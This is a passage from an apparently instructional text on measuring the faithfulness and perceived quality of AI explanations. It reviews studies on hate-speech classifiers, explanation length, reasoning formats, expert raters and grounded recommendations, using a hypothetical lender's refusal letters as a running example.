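Suppose BERT flags a post only because it mentions a religious group, while the annotators highlighted an insult elsewhere in the post. An explanation that cites the insult would be false, even though it matches the highlights perfectly. The faithful explanation names the group, so it wouldn't match them. This is the postcode problem again, and it is why Jacovi and Goldberg reject human-provided answers as a standard for faithfulness.

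Mathew and colleagues treat overlap with the highlights as a measure of plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they remove the words that an explanation marks as important and record how far the model's probability for its answer falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 gives a score of 0.5. The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. When they trained BERT with the highlights and explained it with LIME, the faithfulness score rose from 0.436 to 0.500, while one common measure of overlap fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452.

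Basu and Chakraborty tested directly, on a different dataset, whether overlap with human-marked words correlates with measured faithfulness. For three models, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so they could have missed a smaller one. Overlap was therefore a poor guide to faithfulness in their data, and there is little reason to expect it to be a good one in Aziz's.

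Aziz's near-zero correlations show that participants' faithfulness ratings didn't follow the words other people had highlighted, but not whether participants could detect explanations that misreported BERT. The correlations are still surprising, because both scores depend on human judgement and might be expected to agree a little. Noise from differences between annotators' highlights may partly explain the result. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

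The large number of ratings also makes the results look more precise than they are. Only a third of the ratings concern faithfulness, and each condition has at most 100 explanations to compare with the ground truth. There are probably fewer, because the study also used two other datasets and normal posts in HateXplain have no highlights. Even with 100 explanations and perfectly consistent raters, an observed correlation of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.22. Eight raters are also too few to represent users in general.

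It's also unclear which model some of the explanations were supposed to be faithful to. A GPT model working on its own doesn't explain BERT, and one that sees only BERT's label has to guess the reasons for it. Only the version with SHAP scores had measured information about BERT. Participants rated it about 0.17 points higher for faithfulness, which could mean that they noticed a real difference or were impressed by technical detail.

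Other findings don't depend on the highlights. Participants rated all the GPT explanations clearly above BERT's bare output, and they trusted wrong classifications 96% to 98% as much as correct ones. Which classifications were wrong may partly be a matter of opinion, though. HateXplain's labels are majority votes, and its annotators agreed only moderately (0.46), so participants may have sided with the classifier on some posts.

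Aziz could repair the main analysis by comparing the existing ratings with a measure of BERT's behaviour, such as a word-removal test.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) makes a similar mistake. It supports its faithfulness measure partly by showing that the measure agrees with language models that judged 100 explanations. It also reports a correlation of 0.89 between the method's explanations and the model's own chain of thought. But the judges can be wrong about what drove the model, and the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful.

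### A reporting template

The template has a row for each measure, with enough detail for a reader to see what it measured. The results are invented, and some come from earlier examples.

| Measure | How the lender measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | Ratings of 200 letters, reliability 0.80 | 75% rated at least 4 out of 5 |
| Perceived understandability | Separate ratings of the same letters, reliability 0.85 | 81% rated at least 4 out of 5 |
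| Perceived fairness | Survey of applicants from two groups | 4.2 out of 5 in both groups |
| Faithfulness | Concept edits on five items, 500 runs per version | 60% of letters faithful |
| Simulatability | Officers' predictions with and without letters | 64% and 61% correct |
| Answer accuracy | Written policy, applied by experienced staff | Model right on 92% of real files, 50% of study files |
| Reliance | Officers' decisions on the study files | Accepted 80% of correct and 60% of wrong answers |
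| Bias in decisions | Name swaps on 200 files | Gap of 8 points (2 to 14) |
| Transparency and faithfulness together | Share of unfaithful letters, by rating | 40% in both groups, difference 0 points (−16 to +16) |

Every result should have a confidence interval, though the table omits it from most rows to save space. The faithfulness row has to include the name of the test because, as Sun points out, tests differ in their assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The last row should give the level of comparison, which here is the single letter. If the lender also compares methods or participants, those results need separate rows.

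The lender should publish the full table of 200 letters alongside the template and read the 60 letters that seemed transparent but were unfaithful. If most of them leave out the same influence, such as the postcode, the lender knows what to fix first.

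## Why ratings and objective measures diverge, and when they agree

The lender has 60 letters that readers rated transparent even though they left out the reason for the refusal. It needs to know why readers rated them that way, because each possible cause has a different remedy. Shortening the letters would help if readers favor long letters, but not if they lack the knowledge to spot a false statement.

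### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read a language model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice problems from subjects such as physics and history. In one experiment, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest had 9 words and stated only the answer and the model's confidence.

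Confidence rose with explanation length at both steps, but the extra length didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, where guessing gives 0.5. The data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

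However, people may have responded to the reasons in the explanations rather than to their length, since the longer explanations gave more reasons and the shortest gave none. Comparing a letter that gives reasons with an equally long one that gives none would separate the two effects. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people found full reasoning traces less helpful than summaries of them, which also counts against a simple preference for length.

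The AUC result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers varied how sure the model sounded regardless of whether it was right. People relied on this wording, which pushed the AUC towards 0.5 at every length and may have hidden a small benefit of the longer texts.

### Visible structure

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether a text divided into a plan and numbered parts is as easy to check as it looks. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six. They then added one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, to some of the solutions.

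The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each worked on three problems and saw each one in every format. On one problem, they looked for errors and picked the faulty step. On another, they rated how easy each solution was to understand. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful overall for evaluating AI output.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
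|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution (plan-and-solve) | 13 people (26%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 11 people (22%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 4.12 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 people (22%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 3.28 |
| General template, then solution | 7 people (14%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 3.08 |
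| Direct answer | 3 people (6%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3.66 |
| Several traces and a majority vote | 0 people | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 3.61 |

Five people saw no difference. The last format has larger counts because people judged several traces.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and divided formats but check better with plain traces. The counts support only part of this. Plan-and-solve beat plain traces by two votes, which is no evidence of a real preference (p = 0.84). False alarms differed by three responses (p = 0.42 in an exact test that treats responses as independent). Answering "I cannot determine" also counted as a false alarm, so some of these people may have been unsure.

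The gap in locating errors is much more convincing (p = 0.004), but the percentages leave out people who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. Across all 24 solutions with an error in each format, people located the error in 21 with plain traces and 12 with plan-and-solve, or 88% and 50% (p = 0.01). The six formats form 15 pairs, so a strict significance threshold would be about 0.003, which neither result quite meets. Most likely, plain traces make errors easier to locate and overall preference didn't reflect this, but the data don't show that people prefer the worse format.

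Answers to more specific questions matched the objective measures better. People rated plain traces the easiest to understand, half a point above plan-and-solve, a difference of a little over twice the standard error. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose the series of smaller questions and 10 chose plain traces. Those were the only two formats in which people located at least 90% of the errors. But when asked which format made them most confident about whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose plan-and-solve and only 4 chose plain traces.

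Even ratings for ease of understanding are an imperfect guide to how well people locate errors. Across the six formats, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.06 for overall preference. Neither is significant, because with only six formats a correlation has to reach about 0.89. People located 19 of 21 errors in the series of smaller questions, although that format had the second-lowest rating for ease.

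Plan-and-solve is highly structured, which is a problem for the idea that structure hides errors. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their formats also differed in length, wording and detail. Plan-and-solve may have done badly because it covers the same ground twice, so an error in the solution can make a correct line of the plan look wrong too.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it or answer questions about it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent letter could produce the same illusion, leading readers to rate their understanding highly without having gained any.

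The best evidence with language models comes from Hong and Roth's study, in which volunteers became much more confident in predicting GPT-4's answers after seeing explanations, but hardly more accurate. Their confidence may instead have risen because they saw the questions a second time. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that saw the questions twice without explanations.

If the illusion is at work, ratings should also fall once people have tried to use what they think they know. Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings fell after a test. In the study by Lim and colleagues, people looked for errors in all six formats before voting for the one that made errors easiest to locate, which may be why their votes were fairly accurate.

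If the lender asked applicants to explain the decision in their own words, those who got the vague letter about "amortisation headroom" would soon get stuck, which would expose their misunderstanding. The worst misunderstanding would stay hidden, because an applicant who got the clear but unfaithful letter could write a complete account about debts and feel even surer of it. Only questions about changed applications, like those in the comprehension test, would expose that mistake.

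### Training on human approval

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on human raters' preferences could produce overly convincing explanations, because people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

The models' probabilities contained useful information about the likelihood of an error that their explanations didn't convey. The probability a model gave its own answer separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

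Steyvers and colleagues also offer a rival account that doesn't involve human approval. Once a model has written "The answer is A", the most probable continuation may be a confident argument for A. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help decide between the two accounts, because under the rival account both versions should give overconfident explanations. The study did not make this comparison, so the role of training remains a hypothesis.

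Training on approval could make ratings less informative even if it improves explanations. Suppose a model writes 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful letters, and raters reject only 60 of the unfaithful ones, because of visible flaws. Every rejection then identifies an unfaithful letter. If training eliminates letters with those flaws, the unfaithful share falls from 50% to 29% (40 of 140). But raters now approve every letter, so their ratings can't help identify the 40 that are still unfaithful.

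### Readers' expertise

Experts might notice faults that other readers miss. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared 9 AI experts with 11 lay people. Both groups read 20 short dialogues about a loan decision or a diabetes risk score. For each, they rated two replies to a user's question, one from a fixed template and one by a GPT model. They also saw the data behind the reply and were told to count anything in it that was not in that data as incorrect.

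| Factual correctness (1 to 5) | Template | GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay people | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts rated the GPT replies as significantly less correct than the templates. The lay people rated them as more correct, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Both groups found the GPT replies more coherent, plausible and useful.

Lay people and experts gave the GPT replies almost the same average score, but lay people rated the templates nearly a full point lower than experts did. This doesn't fit well with Feustel and colleagues' suggestion that experts are more critical of text from a language model. The templates were sometimes technical and less polished, so lay readers may have mistaken awkward writing for inaccuracy. A lender that replaced an accurate but clumsy letter with a smoother one could therefore get higher ratings for correctness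 even if the new letter was no more accurate.

Replies about feature-importance scores were the exception. The GPT model worked from a text description of a bar chart and sometimes misread which direction was good. Experts rated these replies 2.35 and the templates 4.55. Lay people also rated them lower (3.29 vs. 3.91), though the difference was not significant (p = 0.093), and still preferred them overall. They may have partly noticed the errors but cared more about the style.

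All of this depends on a measure with very poor reliability. Even among the three raters in each group who agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha for factual correctness (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people. Alpha can be low when nearly all scores are high, even if raters broadly agree, so the experts may have been more consistent than it suggests. But nobody counted the errors in the replies, so the study can't establish that the experts were right. They may also have recognised the language model's style and expected mistakes.

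People who consider themselves experts on a topic don't seem to judge a model's answers any better. Steyvers and colleagues split participants judging GPT-3.5's answers by how well they expected to do on each topic. The AUC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the rest, with no evidence of a real difference.

### Cases of agreement

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that explanations moved people's trust towards the better answer. The study used systems that search documents before answering. In each of 300 comparisons, a participant read two answers to the same question and chose which to trust more. One answer drew on relevant documents, while the other came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect of the topic. The participant then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

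People chose the better answer in 84 comparisons (28%) without explanations and 165 (55%) with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one.

The explanations were unusually direct. The one for a weaker answer stated the answer's flaw, for example that it had no traceable origin or might miss important points, so participants didn't have to find the flaw themselves. They had also just answered the same question, so a new label may have felt like a hint to change their minds. The study included no false labels, which would have shown whether people checked the claims or simply believed them.

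The study also had only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. "Better" meant better sourced or more complete, so the better answer was not necessarily more accurate. Even with the flaws spelled out, participants failed to choose the better answer 45% of the time. Some said the other answer was clearer or more practical, or that a subjective question didn't need sources.

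Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026) ran a much larger randomised experiment in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*. They built a restaurant recommender that shows which similar restaurants, and which of their features, weighed most in each prediction. GPT-4o then wrote explanations that could cite only those restaurants and features. After exclusions, 1,363 people saw a recommendation for a friend with one of these grounded explanations, one of three other kinds, or none.

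The closest competing explanation used SHAP scores that the researchers calculated from a separate model, so it had a weaker connection to the recommender.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Explanation based on SHAP | Grounded explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.73 | 5.35 | < 0.001 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.55 | 5.23 | < 0.001 |
| Satisfaction | 4.94 | 5.42 | < 0.001 |
| Transparency | 5.64 | 5.83 | 0.097 |

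The explanations most closely connected to the recommender therefore got the highest ratings. Length can't explain this, since the two texts had 68 and 67 words. But the clear differences were in trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction. Transparency, the only one of the four ratings about what the recommendation was based on, did not differ significantly.

The design does not rule out causes other than grounding. A language model scored drafts of the grounded explanations on the same six qualities that participants later rated, including trust and persuasiveness, and the system used those scores to choose among the drafts. The SHAP version had no such selection. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole explanation strategies and did not isolate the effect of grounding.

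The scenario may also have favoured the grounded explanation. In the one version that Leng and colleagues print in full, participants first read that the friend liked two casual restaurants with chicken wings and bike parking. The grounded explanation cites exactly these features, while the SHAP explanation mentions free WiFi, options for children and a lively bar. Participants could confirm the grounded explanation from what they had just read, but not most of the SHAP one.

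The analysis also excluded different shares of the roughly 380 people assigned to each group: 15% in the group without an explanation, 34% in the grounded group and 39% in the SHAP group. This imbalance matters most for comparisons with the group that had no explanation. The experiment also didn't test what participants had learned about the recommender, so the agreement is between their ratings and how the researchers built the explanations.

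### Can readers check the explanation?

*In search of verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a possible explanation for all these cases. As Lim and colleagues summarise it, explanations help only when users can verify the answer. Lim and colleagues also cite other research that found people check only when it takes little effort.

| Case | What readers could check | What the account predicts | Result |
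|---|---|---|---|
| Longer explanations | Little, as few knew the subjects | No help in spotting errors | Fits |
| Six reasoning formats | Every step of a short problem | Most help where checking is easiest | Fits for locating errors |
| Expert and lay raters | The data behind each reply | Both groups notice false statements | Only experts clearly marked the GPT replies down |
| Labels on sourced answers | The sources, if they read them | Help only for people who check | People chose better, but nobody recorded whether they checked |
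| Restaurant explanations | The match with the scenario, but not the recommender | No better judgement of the recommender | Untested |

Some of these results are only weak evidence for the account. It doesn't predict which reasoning format is easiest to check, so almost any winner could have been counted as support. The raters' results suggest that having the data on the screen isn't enough if people don't know how to read it. Earlier results fit the account better. Explanations clearly helped with verbal logic questions, where people could follow each step, and sources helped people reject wrong answers to factual questions.

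Another result from Steyvers and colleagues is the hardest for the account to explain. They used their participants' responses to simulate a model that writes "I am not sure" when the probability it assigns to its answer is low and "I am sure" when it is high. In the simulation, people's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones better than it did with ordinary explanations, even though people had nothing to check and simply believed an accurate statement.

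Fok and Weld could reply that this didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' own answers were no more accurate with the matched wording. Someone who suspects that A is wrong still has to know that C is right. But a loan officer who doubts a refusal can send the file to a colleague, so knowing when to doubt would be useful in itself.

Ratings can therefore agree with objective measures either because readers check the text or because the text is accurate and readers believe it without checking it. The second kind of agreement disappears when the text is wrong. In the same experiment, people also trusted "I am sure" when the researchers had added it regardless of the model's confidence. The labels in Łajewska and Balog's study may have worked the same way.

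The account is also about checking answers. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires a different method, because an officer can't tell from the documents in a file which item led the model to refuse.

The lender could let half its officers check that by giving them a button that changes one item in the file and reruns the model several times to allow for chance. If Fok and Weld's account extends to faithfulness, those officers should start to rate the unfaithful letters lower, while the other officers' ratings should stay as uninformative as before. The lender should also record how often officers press the button, because it can only improve their ratings if they use it.
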